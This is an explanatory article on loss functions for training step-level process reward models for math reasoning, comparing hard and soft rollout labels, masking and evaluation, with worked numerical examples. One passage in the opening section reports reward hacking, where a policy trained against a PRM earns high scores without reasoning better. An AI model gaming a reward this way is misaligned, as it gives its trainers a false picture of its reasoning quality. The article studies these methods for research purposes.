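# Training losses for step-level process reward classifiers

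## What a step-level reward classifier learns from

A process reward model (PRM) is a neural network that scores each step of a worked solution to a problem. The solution usually comes from a language model, and the problem is usually mathematical, because a program can then check the final answer against a known one. The older outcome reward model gives one score to the whole solution, so it doesn't show where a bad solution went wrong. Researchers train a PRM on solutions with a label on each step by minimizing a loss, which is a formula that measures how badly the scores fit the labels. The choice of loss depends a good deal on what the labels record.

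The oldest use of a PRM is to choose among finished solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) built a PRM from GPT-4 and used it to choose among many sampled solutions to each problem. The chosen solutions had the right answer for 78.2% of 500 held-out problems from MATH, a set of competition problems. A PRM can also guide a search by scoring unfinished solutions. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a search in software testing where the PRM scores every path opened so far and the three best continue to the next step.

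The scores can also serve as rewards for training a language model by reinforcement learning. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, gave a reward at the end of each step and raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, from 77.9% to 84.1%. Rewards from an outcome model raised it to 81.8%. This is the riskiest use of the scores, because a PRM is itself a learned model and, as *VeriGate* (2026) points out, can be biased or miscalibrated. The model in training may find ways to earn high scores without reasoning better. Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, saw this "reward hacking" begin quickly with a PRM trained on ground-truth labels.

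### From a language model to one number per step

A language model ordinarily outputs a probability for every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. A PRM has to output a single number at the end of each step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, took out the layer that predicts the next token and put in two linear layers, which turn the network's internal state at the last token of step $t$ into one raw score $z_t$. The sigmoid function squeezes that score into a probability:

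$$p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}}$$

The score of step $t$ depends on the step and its prefix, which consists of the problem and all the steps before step $t$. The network computes every score in one pass over the whole solution.

The alternative is to leave the language model's architecture unchanged and train it to produce one of two label words after each step. Wang and colleagues did this with two special tokens, one for steps with potential and one for steps without, and *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) still uses the probability of the positive word as the step's score. If the network gives the positive word a raw score $a$ and the negative word a raw score $b$, and the probabilities are normalized over these two words alone, the probability of the positive word is $e^a/(e^a+e^b) = \sigma(a-b)$. So $a-b$ serves as $z_t$, and a loss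 written in terms of $z_t$ works for either design.

*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) divides the losses for these classifiers into two families. A pointwise loss compares each step's score with that step's label, while a pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two scores.

Some newer verifiers, including the one in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), write a critique before giving a verdict. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, reports that such generative models perform better than classifiers on unfamiliar data. Classifiers take less compute to run because they generate no text, and they remain competitive. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, the classifier that Zhang's team released, had the best overall result in the error-finding comparison in *Learning Process Rewards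 via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

### Where the labels come from

The most direct way to get step labels is to have people write them. For the dataset PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues had annotators mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, where neutral meant misleading or unhelpful but technically valid. The training set has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Annotators stopped at the first wrong step to reduce the cost, but the labels were still expensive, and most later work has looked for cheaper sources.

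One cheaper source is a judge model, a second language model instructed to check each step. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to check 860,000 solutions. A judge's reliability varies with the kind of step. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which concerns question answering with a search tool, the researchers' labels on 50 solutions matched the judge's 84% of the time. In a second audit, a stronger model's labels agreed closely with the judge's on steps that gave an answer ($\kappa = 0.82$, where 0 is chance) but very little on intermediate reasoning steps ($\kappa = 0.12$), though intermediate steps made up only a tenth of the audit.

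The other cheap source needs no judge, only the known final answer. Take a solution up to and including step $t$, and have a language model finish it from there $K$ times. Each of these completions is a rollout. Count the rollouts that end in the right answer and call the count $k_t$. The soft label is the success rate of the step, also called its Monte Carlo value:

$$y_t^{\text{soft}} = \frac{k_t}{K}$$

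The hard label is 1 if any rollout at all succeeds:

$$y_t^{\text{hard}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } k_t \ge 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } k_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

Wang and colleagues introduced both for PRM training. They labelled about 440,000 solutions without human annotators, using a 7-billion-parameter model to generate $K = 8$ completions per step. Zhang and colleagues also generated eight completions per step. "Hard label" can also mean any step label of 0 or 1, whether it comes from a person, a judge or a threshold on the success rate.

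The best-known PRMs still learn from people, judges and rollouts, but researchers keep looking for other sources. For example, *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) derives step scores from how a mixture-of-experts model routes tokens among its sub-networks.

### A correct step and a promising step

A person or a judge model labels whether a step is correct, while rollouts estimate how likely the solution is to reach the right answer from that step. Wang and colleagues explicitly defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. Zhang and colleagues object that this turns a PRM into a value model, the reinforcement learning term for a predictor of future success. They argue that correctness is a fixed property of the step, whereas the success rate also depends on the model that completes the solution. The same step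 may get a higher soft label if a stronger model does the rollouts.

A step's success rate does not always match its correctness. A correct first step on a very hard problem may have a success rate near zero, and a wrong step can still precede a right answer. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, had experts read model-written solutions whose final answers were right. The experts found errors in 3.5% of these solutions on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems.

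*Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (Li and Li, 2024) includes a seven-step solution by Llama-3-70B-Instruct to the problem of finding all $x$ with $x = \sqrt{11-2x} + 4$. The table below illustrates the difference using the actual steps and errors from that solution, with invented rollout counts to show how the labels work.

| Step | Result of the step | True label | Successful rollouts of 8 (invented) | Soft label | Hard label |
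|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x − 4 = √(11 − 2x) | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | (x − 4)² = (√(11 − 2x))² | 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | x² − 8x + 16 = 11 − 2x | 1 | 7 | 0.875 | 1 |
| 4 | x² − 8x + 5 = 2x | 0 | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| 5 | x² − 10x + 5 = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | (x − 5)(x − 1) = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | The answer is 5 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first error is in step 4, which drops the minus sign from −2x on the right-hand side. Step 5 applies valid algebra to that incorrect equation. Step 6 does not follow from step 5, because (x − 5)(x − 1) multiplies out to x² − 6x + 5, which happens to be the expression the solution would have reached without the error in step 4. Step 7 keeps x = 1, which does not satisfy the original equation (√9 + 4 is 7), so the only correct answer is x = 5.

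Whether to call step 5 "wrong" is a matter of convention. Zheng and colleagues regard correctness after a first error as ambiguous because a step can be valid given the previous steps and still belong to a solution that has already gone wrong. Lightman and colleagues avoid the problem by not labelling steps after the first error, and Zhang and colleagues delete everything after the first step labelled 0. Li and Li note that many training sets mark all later steps as wrong. The true labels in the table follow this convention.

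The any-success rule gets only the most important label wrong. It marks the sign slip in step 4 as correct, a false positive, because a single rollout from that step happened to reach the right answer. A rollout could do this by jumping to (x − 5)(x − 1) = 0, as the real solution did, then testing both roots in the original equation and finishing with x = 5. The soft label does reflect the error, falling from 0.875 at step 3 to 0.125 at step 4, but it also gives three fully correct steps labels below 1.

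*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* instead compares a step's success rate with that of its prefix. At one setting of its threshold, a step counts as positive only if the rate has not dropped. For a first step, or after a prefix with no successes, the rate must be at least 0.5. On the counts above, this rule recovers all seven true labels, but it is sensitive to sampling noise. With eight rollouts and a true success probability of 0.75, the standard deviation of the count is more than one success, so a harmless step would be labeled 0 if the count happened to fall from seven to six.

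### How researchers test the result

PRMs are usually tested with best-of-N. A language model samples N solutions to each problem, the PRM scores them, and the experimenter measures how often the highest-scoring solution has the right final answer. The accuracy of a majority vote among the N answers, which needs no PRM, serves as a baseline. The share of problems where at least one of the N answers is right is the upper limit. Zhang and colleagues sampled eight solutions per problem from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven benchmarks and found an average baseline of 66.2% and an average upper limit of 74.7%. In that setup, a PRM could improve on majority voting by at most 8.5 points on average.

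Best-of-N needs one score per solution, so an aggregation rule has to combine the step scores. Wang and colleagues take the minimum, so a solution scores only as high as its worst step. Lightman and colleagues multiply the scores and interpret the product as the probability that every step is correct. Others use only the last step's score. Li and Li's Process Q-value Model (PQM) paper also lists the scores that an ordinary cross-entropy classifier gave the seven steps above: 0.916, 0.882, 0.848, 0.628, 0.584, 0.489 and 0.399. The minimum and the last score are both 0.399, but the product is 0.049. The product also shrinks as a solution gets longer, even if its steps score just as high. Seven steps at 0.95 each give 0.70, and fourteen give 0.49. The best rule depends partly on whether the labels recorded correctness or success probability.

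Because best-of-N checks only the final answer, a PRM loses nothing by picking a solution that got there through bad reasoning. ProcessBench tests the steps directly. It has 3,400 solutions, written by twelve open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two Olympiad-level sets, and the task is to name the first wrong step or to report that there is none. At least three experts had to agree on each case; Zheng and colleagues threw out about 30% of the solutions for want of agreement. The headline figure combines the accuracy on flawed solutions, $A_{\text{flawed}}$, with the accuracy on correct ones, $A_{\text{correct}}$, in a harmonic mean:

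$$F_1 = \frac{2\,A_{\text{flawed}}\,A_{\text{correct}}}{A_{\text{flawed}} + A_{\text{correct}}}$$

Because F1 is a harmonic mean, a classifier that passes nearly every solution scores low. One classifier that Zhang and colleagues trained on the Math-Shepherd data passed 95.0% of the correct solutions in the Omni-MATH part but found the first error in only 4.0% of the flawed ones, which gave it an F1 of 7.7.

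Using scalar scores to locate an error also requires a threshold. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses 0.5 and picks the first step that scores below it. For the seven scores above, that is step 6, two steps too late. Any threshold above 0.628 and up to 0.848 would have picked step 4. Zheng and colleagues tuned the threshold on the GSM8K part for two of the PRMs they tested. An F1 score therefore depends on the threshold as well as the classifier, and a loss that shifts all scores up or down can change the F1 score without changing the order of the step scores.

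*PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) covers more kinds of error and has 83,456 step labels on 6,216 problems. GPT-4o made most of the test cases by planting errors in correct solutions from PRM800K. Volunteers checked a tenth of the cases and judged over 92% of the changes valid. The cases fall under simplicity, soundness and sensitivity, which includes missing conditions and subtle traps. In the simplicity cases, a PRM is supposed to flag redundant steps even though they are not false, so PRMBench partly tests a third idea of what a bad step is. Its PRMScore is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for spotting good steps and one for spotting bad ones.

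Song and colleagues also ran best-of-8 with seven PRMs and found almost no relation between the models' best-of-8 and PRMScore rankings, with a rank correlation of −0.05. This correlation is uncertain because the seven best-of-8 averages lay within 2.4 points of each other, and small differences could change their order. The PRMScores ranged from 47.0 to 65.5, and the lowest belonged to a Math-Shepherd model that came second in best-of-8.

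## Binary cross-entropy on hard labels

Once every step has a label of 0 or 1, training a PRM is a two-class classification problem, and the standard loss for that is binary cross-entropy. For a solution of $T$ steps with labels $y_t$ and scores $p_t$, it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\,y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\Big]$$

with natural logarithms. At each step only one of the two terms is non-zero. A step labelled 1 adds $-\log p_t$ and a step labelled 0 adds $-\log(1-p_t)$. Either term is near zero when the score is close to the label, and grows without limit as the score approaches the opposite label.

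The table applies this to the seven-step solution from the previous section, using the true labels and the scores that Li and Li published for a cross-entropy classifier.

| Step | Label | Score | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.916 | 0.088 | −0.084 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.882 | 0.126 | −0.118 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.848 | 0.165 | −0.152 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.628 | 0.989 | 0.628 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.584 | 0.877 | 0.584 |
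| 6 | 0 | 0.489 | 0.671 | 0.489 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.509 | 0.399 |

The mean loss is 0.49, compared with 0.69 for a classifier that assigns every step a probability of 0.5. Steps 5 to 7, which come after the first error, account for 60% of the total loss. The mean over the first four steps is 0.34.

The last column shows how hard each step pulls on its own raw score $z_t$ (the logit). Since $p_t = \sigma(z_t)$, the derivative of $\log p_t$ with respect to $z_t$ is $1-p_t$, and the derivative of $\log(1-p_t)$ is $-p_t$. For the loss $\ell_t$ of a single step this gives

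$$\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial z_t} = -y_t(1-p_t) + (1-y_t)\,p_t = p_t - y_t$$

The gradient with respect to each raw score is the predicted probability minus the label. Training moves the score in the opposite direction, strongly down at step 4 and slightly up at step 1. The gradient's magnitude never exceeds 1, and it shrinks as the predicted probability approaches the label.

A listing in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) implements this in a few lines of code. It computes the loss of every step in a batch, multiplies it by a mask of ones and zeros, and divides the sum by the number of ones. Published versions differ in the divisor. Wang and colleagues sum over the steps of a solution without dividing, whereas Li and Li divide by the number of steps in the solution, so a step in a long solution has less weight than a step in a short one. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State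 Propagation* divides by the number of labelled steps in the whole dataset, so every step has equal weight.

PRMs that answer with a label token use nearly the same loss. The software-testing PRM in *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* is trained to maximize the log-probability of the correct label token, and its predictions matched 77.1% of the labels in a human-verified test set. If the probability is normalized over the whole vocabulary, the loss equals binary cross-entropy plus the negative logarithm of the two label tokens' total probability, a term that only trains the model to answer with one of the two.

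### What the score converges to

Suppose the training data contained the same step after the same prefix many times, with a share $\pi$ of the copies labelled 1. The average gradient with respect to their shared raw score would be $p - \pi$, which is zero only at $p = \pi$. The second derivative, $p(1-p)$, is positive, so this is the minimum. Binary cross-entropy therefore pushes $p$ towards the probability that this step after this prefix is labelled 1. In practice each prefix usually occurs only once, so the network has to estimate the probability from similar steps.

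The meaning of that probability depends on the source of the labels. With human labels, it is the chance that an annotator would accept the step. With rollout labels, it is the chance that the success count clears the cut-off, which can be far from the success rate. Li and Li describe a limiting case in which these quantities are equal. If a solver never goes wrong after a correct step and never recovers after a wrong one, every success probability is exactly 1 or 0, so the hard labels are the success probabilities.

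Trained classifiers only approximate the optimum. Lightman and colleagues found that their largest PRM was slightly biased towards positive labels. When they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if its probability of being negative exceeded 20%. This rule would correctly place the first error in the table above at step 4, whereas a 50% threshold places it at step 6.

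### Three classes or two

Lightman and colleagues trained their PRM to predict separate probabilities for positive, neutral and negative labels, rather than for two classes, so that they could decide at test time how to treat the neutral ones. Their labelling instructions define a neutral step as correct, reasonable and easy to verify, and a positive step as one that also makes progress towards the solution.

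Counting neutral steps as positive or negative made little difference. When the PRM chose among 1,860 solutions per problem by the product of their step scores, it reached 78.2% with neutral counted as positive and 77.4% with neutral counted as negative. Using the minimum step score instead gave 77.6% and 77.8%. The larger gap is four problems out of 500. Wang and colleagues likewise found little difference between training with three classes and with two, and chose two.

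This is partly because, at the optimum, a three-class model predicts the share of each label, so adding its positive and neutral probabilities gives the same number a two-class model would learn if those two labels were merged before training. The third class can still affect how well the network learns from limited data.

*FreePRM* (2025) brought back a third class for another purpose. Its training labels are crude because every step of a solution gets the label of the final answer. For each step, the network divides its probability among "right", "wrong" and "buffer", a class meant to absorb steps with doubtful labels. To keep the buffer from absorbing everything, a random draw at each step decides whether the buffer's probability counts.

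### Leaving out the steps after the first error

Lightman and colleagues stopped at the first wrong step both to limit labeling costs and to allow a clean comparison with outcome labels. Both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution, and for a flawed one the step labels add only the location of the first mistake. Zhang and colleagues deleted the steps after the first mistake to avoid training the model on confusing data.

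With the later steps masked out, binary cross-entropy has a second interpretation. Let $j$ be the position of the first error, with $j = T+1$ if there is none. Read each score $p_t$ as the probability that step $t$ is correct given that all earlier steps were. The chain rule of probability then gives

$$P(j) = (1-p_j)\prod_{t<j} p_t \quad (j \le T), \qquad P(T+1) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

These probabilities sum to 1. Taking the negative logarithm of the first expression gives

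$$-\log P(j) = -\log(1-p_j) - \sum_{t<j}\log p_t$$

which is the cross-entropy of $j-1$ steps labelled 1 followed by one step labelled 0, summed over the steps instead of averaged. Minimizing the masked loss is therefore maximum likelihood for the position of the first error. Gadetsky and colleagues write supervised PRM training in this form from the start. In the running example, the first four losses sum to 1.367, and $e^{-1.367} = 0.255$ is the probability that this formula assigns to a first error at step 4.

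The mask also changes what a score means. If the later steps stay in training with the label 0, the label of step $t$ indicates whether the solution is free of errors up to that point. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines correctness as a property of everything written so far, so a solution stays incorrect once it contains an error. An ideal score $p_t$ is then the probability that no error has occurred by step $t$. It already accounts for the earlier steps, and the probability that the first error occurs at step $t$ is $p_{t-1} - p_t$, with $p_0 = 1$. The table applies both interpretations to the published scores.

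| First error at | If trained with the mask | If later steps were labelled 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Step 2 | 0.108 | 0.034 |
| Step 3 | 0.123 | 0.034 |
| Step 4 | 0.255 | 0.220 |
| Step 5 | 0.179 | 0.044 |
| Step 6 | 0.128 | 0.095 |
| Step 7 | 0.074 | 0.090 |
| No error | 0.049 | 0.399 |

The right-hand column fits this classifier better, because Li and Li trained it on the Math-Shepherd data with all steps after the first error labelled 0. Step 4 is the most likely place for the first error on either interpretation, so the classifier located the mistake better than the 0.5 threshold suggests. But the probability that the whole solution is correct is 0.049 on one interpretation and 0.399 on the other. Multiplying the scores is right for a masked classifier, but for one trained with later steps labelled 0 it counts the early steps repeatedly, so the last score alone is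 the better choice.

In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) turned the first interpretation into a full method, conditional reward modeling. Most of its loss is the masked cross-entropy above, although they present it as a break with step-by-step classification. The two losses are identical on correct solutions. On flawed ones, the new loss adds a single term, $-\log(1 - \prod_t p_t)$, to account for an error having occurred somewhere. In the running example, that term is 0.05, compared with 1.367 for the position of the error. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and the same training data, the method scored 56.6% on the 500 MATH problems in best-of-128, against 54.6% for an ordinary cross-entropy PRM. In best-of-8, the ordinary PRM was ahead, 54.2% to 53.0%.

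Masking every step after the first error discards useful labels when the later steps can still be labelled meaningfully. *BioPRM* (2026), for example, checks the steps of laboratory protocols, where one wrong operation does not automatically make the following ones wrong and a protocol can have several independent errors. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* raises a similar point about models that notice and repair their own mistakes. Human-labelled data has so few steps written after an error that the paper used a judge model to build about 10,000 pairs of neighbouring steps for testing how its PRM handled errors and repairs. A PRM trained with masking gets no training signal on such steps, so its scores for them are extrapolations. This is harmless for finding the first error, but in best-of-N the final score may include every step of a flawed solution.

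### Where to cut the success rate

Labels from people or a judge arrive as classes, but rollouts produce a count, and someone has to choose the cut-off. The usual rule assigns the label 1 if any rollout succeeds. If each of eight independent rollouts succeeds with probability $q$, then

$$P(\text{label} = 1) = 1 - (1-q)^8$$

At $q = 0.1$, a step from which nine attempts in ten fail still has a 0.57 probability of being labeled correct. The table compares this rule with two stricter ones.

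| True success probability | At least 1 of 8 | At least 4 of 8 | At least 7 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.37 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Cross-entropy converges to the probability of the label, so these columns are also the scores an ideal classifier would give. Under the any-success rule, a score of 0.5 corresponds to a success probability of only 0.083. The cross-entropy classifier gave the wrong step 4 a score of 0.628, which from an ideal classifier trained on any-success labels would mean a success probability of about 0.12. This is another reason to be wary of using 0.5 as a universal threshold.

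If a step is labelled 1 whenever at least one rollout from it reaches the correct answer, more rollouts don't make the labels more accurate. With sixteen rollouts, a step whose rollouts each succeed with probability $q = 0.1$ gets the label 1 with probability 0.81, and with enough rollouts almost any step from which recovery is possible will get it. If the label instead depends on whether the fraction of successful rollouts reaches a fixed cut-off, extra rollouts reduce the noise in that fraction.

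Zhang and colleagues found that stricter cut-offs produced worse PRMs, both in best-of-8 and on ProcessBench. They used three million training examples with eight rollouts per step and raised the cut-off from 1/8 to 7/8 in steps of 1/8. They recommend treating a step as wrong only if all eight rollouts fail.

The right-hand columns of the table suggest why. Correct steps on hard problems often have modest success rates, and a strict rule labels them wrong. A step with a 50% chance of success passes the seven-of-eight rule only 4% of the time. Deleting every step after the first 0 label makes this worse. In the running example, with its invented counts of 6, 6, 7, 1, 0, 0 and 0, a cut-off of seven successes would label the correct first step as wrong and discard the rest of the solution. The any-success rule would wrongly label the fourth step as correct, while any cut-off from two to six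 would label all seven steps correctly. The any-success rule was still best on average in the sweep, where the rollouts came from strong mathematical models. A weaker or stronger model would shift the success rates and might shift the best cut-off too. Training on the success rate itself, the subject of the next section, avoids having to choose a cut-off.

### Does the loss treat steps independently?

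Li and Li's main objection to binary cross-entropy, shared by Zhang, Shan and colleagues, is that it treats the steps of a solution as independent. This is true of the formula, where each term contains one score and one label, but not of the classifier. Each score depends on the step and its whole prefix, as *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out, though not on any later step. The classifier can therefore give a low score to a step that contradicts an assumption made five lines earlier. The terms also share one set of network weights, so a correction at one step changes the scores of others.

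Binary cross-entropy can sum separate terms without assuming that the events are independent. The chain rule writes any joint probability as a product of conditional probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum. This is why language models can learn from a sum of one term per token, even though each token depends heavily on the ones before it. The first-error log-likelihood is the same kind of sum, so with the mask in place, binary cross-entropy can represent any pattern of dependence that affects where the first error falls.

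Separate terms also have the advantage of giving each labelled step its own target. Jia and colleagues instead trained only on final answers, using the highest error probability in a solution as the prediction for the whole solution. The PRM quickly degenerated into an outcome model, with meaningful predictions only at the last step. Similarly, when Zhang, Shan and colleagues removed the term for the position of the first error and kept the two that need only the final answer, best-of-128 accuracy fell from 56.6% to 38.2%. Restoring the position labels for a tenth of the data raised it to 47.6%.

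Because the loss treats each step separately, no term compares two scores. The gradient at step 4 is 0.628 whether step 3 scored 0.848 or 0.5, so the loss doesn't directly reward a drop from step 3 to step 4, and a wrong step can keep a higher score than a correct alternative (pairwise losses address this). The formula also doesn't prevent scores from rising again after an error, even when every later label is 0. Neither problem would matter with unlimited data, since each score would reach its own correct value, but when data is limited or noisy, a loss on score differences or an enforced order may help the network reach those values.

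The other drawback is that labels on final answers, which are cheap and plentiful, can directly train only the last score, because the loss is a sum of separate terms. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* links the scores. At each step, its network estimates the probability that a valid solution becomes invalid and the probability that an invalid one is repaired, and uses both to update the solution's estimated state. An error in the predicted outcome therefore produces gradients at every earlier step. Blocking those gradients and leaving the rest unchanged reduced accuracy in a step-by-step search from 72.2% to 65.5%, and the ProcessBench score from 65.8 to 61.8.

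In their other results, the linked model trained on step labels alone averaged 72.0% in best-of-N, against 69.1% for a plain cross-entropy PRM, and about 59.7% against 56.6% in the search. Some of that difference may come from the linked model's different architecture. Adding answer labels raised the linked model to 74.4% and 72.2%. Plain cross-entropy gained even more, rising to 73.6% and 69.3%, when the researchers applied the answer label to the last step. Most of the improvement over the original PRM therefore came from the additional labels. Linking the scores added another 0.8 points in best-of-N and 2.9 in the search, where the PRM has to judge unfinished solutions.

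## Cross-entropy and squared error on estimated success probabilities

With soft labels, the target for step $t$ is the success rate $y_t = k_t/K$ instead of a 0 or 1. Binary cross-entropy works with such a fraction without any change to its formula:

$$\ell_{\text{CE}} = -y_t\log p_t-(1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)$$

The alternative is squared error, the usual loss for regression:

$$\ell_{\text{SE}} = (p_t-y_t)^2$$

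Wang and colleagues proposed cross-entropy for both soft and hard labels. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) also used it for both in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*. Zhang and colleagues used cross-entropy for hard labels but squared error for soft ones.

A PRM that answers with a label word can also learn from soft labels, with a target probability of $y_t$ for the positive word and $1 - y_t$ for the negative word. But standard language-model training uses a single correct next token as the target, so Wang and colleagues trained their PRM on hard labels to keep the training pipeline unmodified.

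### The same minimum with different gradients

Suppose each rollout from a step succeeds with probability $q$. The measured success rate varies from one batch of rollouts to the next, but its average is $q$. Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so its expected value is $-q\log p-(1-q)\log(1-p)$, which is smallest at $p=q$. For squared error, the expected value is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\left(p-\tfrac{k}{K}\right)^2\right] = (p-q)^2 + \frac{q(1-q)}{K}$$

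The last term does not contain $p$, so the minimum is again at $p=q$. Extra rollouts make the target less noisy without changing its expected value. Under the any-success rule, by contrast, the ideal score rises with the number of rollouts.

Cross-entropy is linear in the target, so the loss on a soft label of $k/K$ equals the average loss over $K$ copies of the step, each with a hard label from one rollout ($k$ labels of 1 and $K-k$ labels of 0). Training on the soft label therefore gives the same gradient as averaging over the hard-labelled copies.

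The two losses differ in how strongly they pull on the raw score $z_t$. The sigmoid has slope $p_t(1-p_t)$, which cancels out of the cross-entropy gradient but stays in the other one:

$$\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{CE}}}{\partial z_t}=p_t-y_t, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{SE}}}{\partial z_t}=2(p_t-y_t)\,p_t(1-p_t)$$

The table shows both gradients for a step from which every rollout failed, so that its target is 0.

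| Score | Cross-entropy gradient | Squared-error gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

For a hopeless step, the squared-error gradient peaks at a score of two thirds and shrinks as the score rises further. When a classifier is almost certain that such a step is fine, squared error corrects it only a tenth as much as cross-entropy does. The smaller gradient also slows the damage when the score is right and the label is wrong.

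The losses also weight errors differently. If the true success probability is 0.50 and the score is 0.58, the squared error is 0.0064, and it is the same if the probability is 0.02 and the score is 0.10. Cross-entropy exceeds its minimum by 0.013 in the first case and by 0.051 in the second. It therefore gives more weight than squared error to distinguishing a nearly hopeless step from one with a one-in-ten chance of success, which matters for finding errors.

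All of this assumes a sigmoid output. Squared error also works on the raw score, where its gradient is $2(z_t-y_t)$ and does not saturate, but scores can then fall outside the range from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues describe a scalar output for their squared-error model without specifying a sigmoid, so it is unclear whether the weak gradients in the table affected it.

The next table uses the seven-step solution again, with the published scores and the invented rollout counts. A positive gradient means that training lowers the score.

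| Step | True label | Score | Soft label | Cross-entropy, any-success label | Cross-entropy, soft label | Squared error, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.916 | 0.75 | −0.084 | 0.166 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.882 | 0.75 | −0.118 | 0.132 | 0.027 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.848 | 0.875 | −0.152 | −0.027 | −0.007 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.628 | 0.125 | −0.372 | 0.503 | 0.235 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.584 | 0 | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.284 |
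| 6 | 0 | 0.489 | 0 | 0.489 | 0.489 | 0.244 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.399 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.399 | 0.191 |

At step 4, where the sign slip occurs, one lucky rollout makes the hard label 1, so training on it raises the score of a wrong step, while training on the soft label lowers that score. At steps 1 and 2, however, the soft label lowers the scores of two correct steps that the hard label would have raised. Much of the dispute over soft labels depends on which effect is larger in a given dataset.

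### How noisy the targets are

The standard deviation of a success rate from $K$ independent rollouts is

$$\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{K}}$$

With eight rollouts, the standard deviation of a step's target is about 0.18 at $q=0.5$ and 0.11 at $q=0.1$ or $0.9$. A step with $q=0.5$ gets a target of at most 0.25 or at least 0.75 in 29% of cases. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many rollouts. The difference between the targets of two neighbouring steps is noisier still, with a standard deviation of 0.25 when both steps have $q=0.5$.

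The noise has no systematic direction, so it averages out over many similar steps as long as the network does not memorize individual targets. To check how far the labels themselves improve, Wang and colleagues annotated 160 steps from GSM8K solutions by hand and compared these annotations with labels from rollouts. With four rollouts per step from a 70-billion-parameter model, the any-success labels were right 86% of the time. Their accuracy declined with more rollouts, which the researchers attribute to false positives, while the soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. Larger models also produced better labels.

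Wang and colleagues report no substantial difference between verifiers trained on soft and hard labels, though they give no figures for the comparison. They attribute this to the hard labels already being good. That is plausible for grade-school problems, where most correct steps have high success rates and the two kinds of label are nearly the same.

### Experiments that favour soft labels

Luo and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, found a clear difference using OmegaPRM, a dataset they built from the 12,000 MATH training problems. To find the first error in a solution, they ran eight rollouts from its midpoint. If any reached the correct answer, they searched the second half for the error, and otherwise the first half, repeating this until they had isolated a short step. They stored the rollouts in a tree and prioritized wrong solutions that branched off from promising prefixes, since those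 contain mistakes the solver should have avoided. This produced 1.5 million labelled steps.

They then trained one PRM with soft labels, one with hard (any-success) labels, and one with a pairwise loss on alternative steps from the same prefix. The soft-label PRM classified 70.1% of test steps correctly, compared with 63.3% for hard labels and 64.2% for the pairwise loss. The soft-label and hard-label PRMs both used cross-entropy, so the 6.8-point gap between them comes from the labels, not the loss.

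The gap is hard to interpret because the paper describes the test set only as a small set built from MATH test problems. It does not say how many steps the set contains, who or what labelled them, or which score counted as a prediction of "correct". If the two accuracies came from independent samples, a gap of 6.8 points would need about 380 steps to reach two standard errors.

The missing threshold is a bigger problem. A score of 0.5 means a success probability of 0.5 for an ideal soft-label classifier, but only 0.083 for an ideal hard-label classifier trained with the any-success rule. If Luo and colleagues used 0.5 for both and people labelled the test steps, the hard-label model would have accepted many wrong steps that can still lead to a correct answer, and a different threshold might have narrowed the gap. If the test labels came from the any-success rule instead, the hard-label model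 was tested on the same kind of label it was trained to predict, and it would be more striking that it did worse than the soft-label model.

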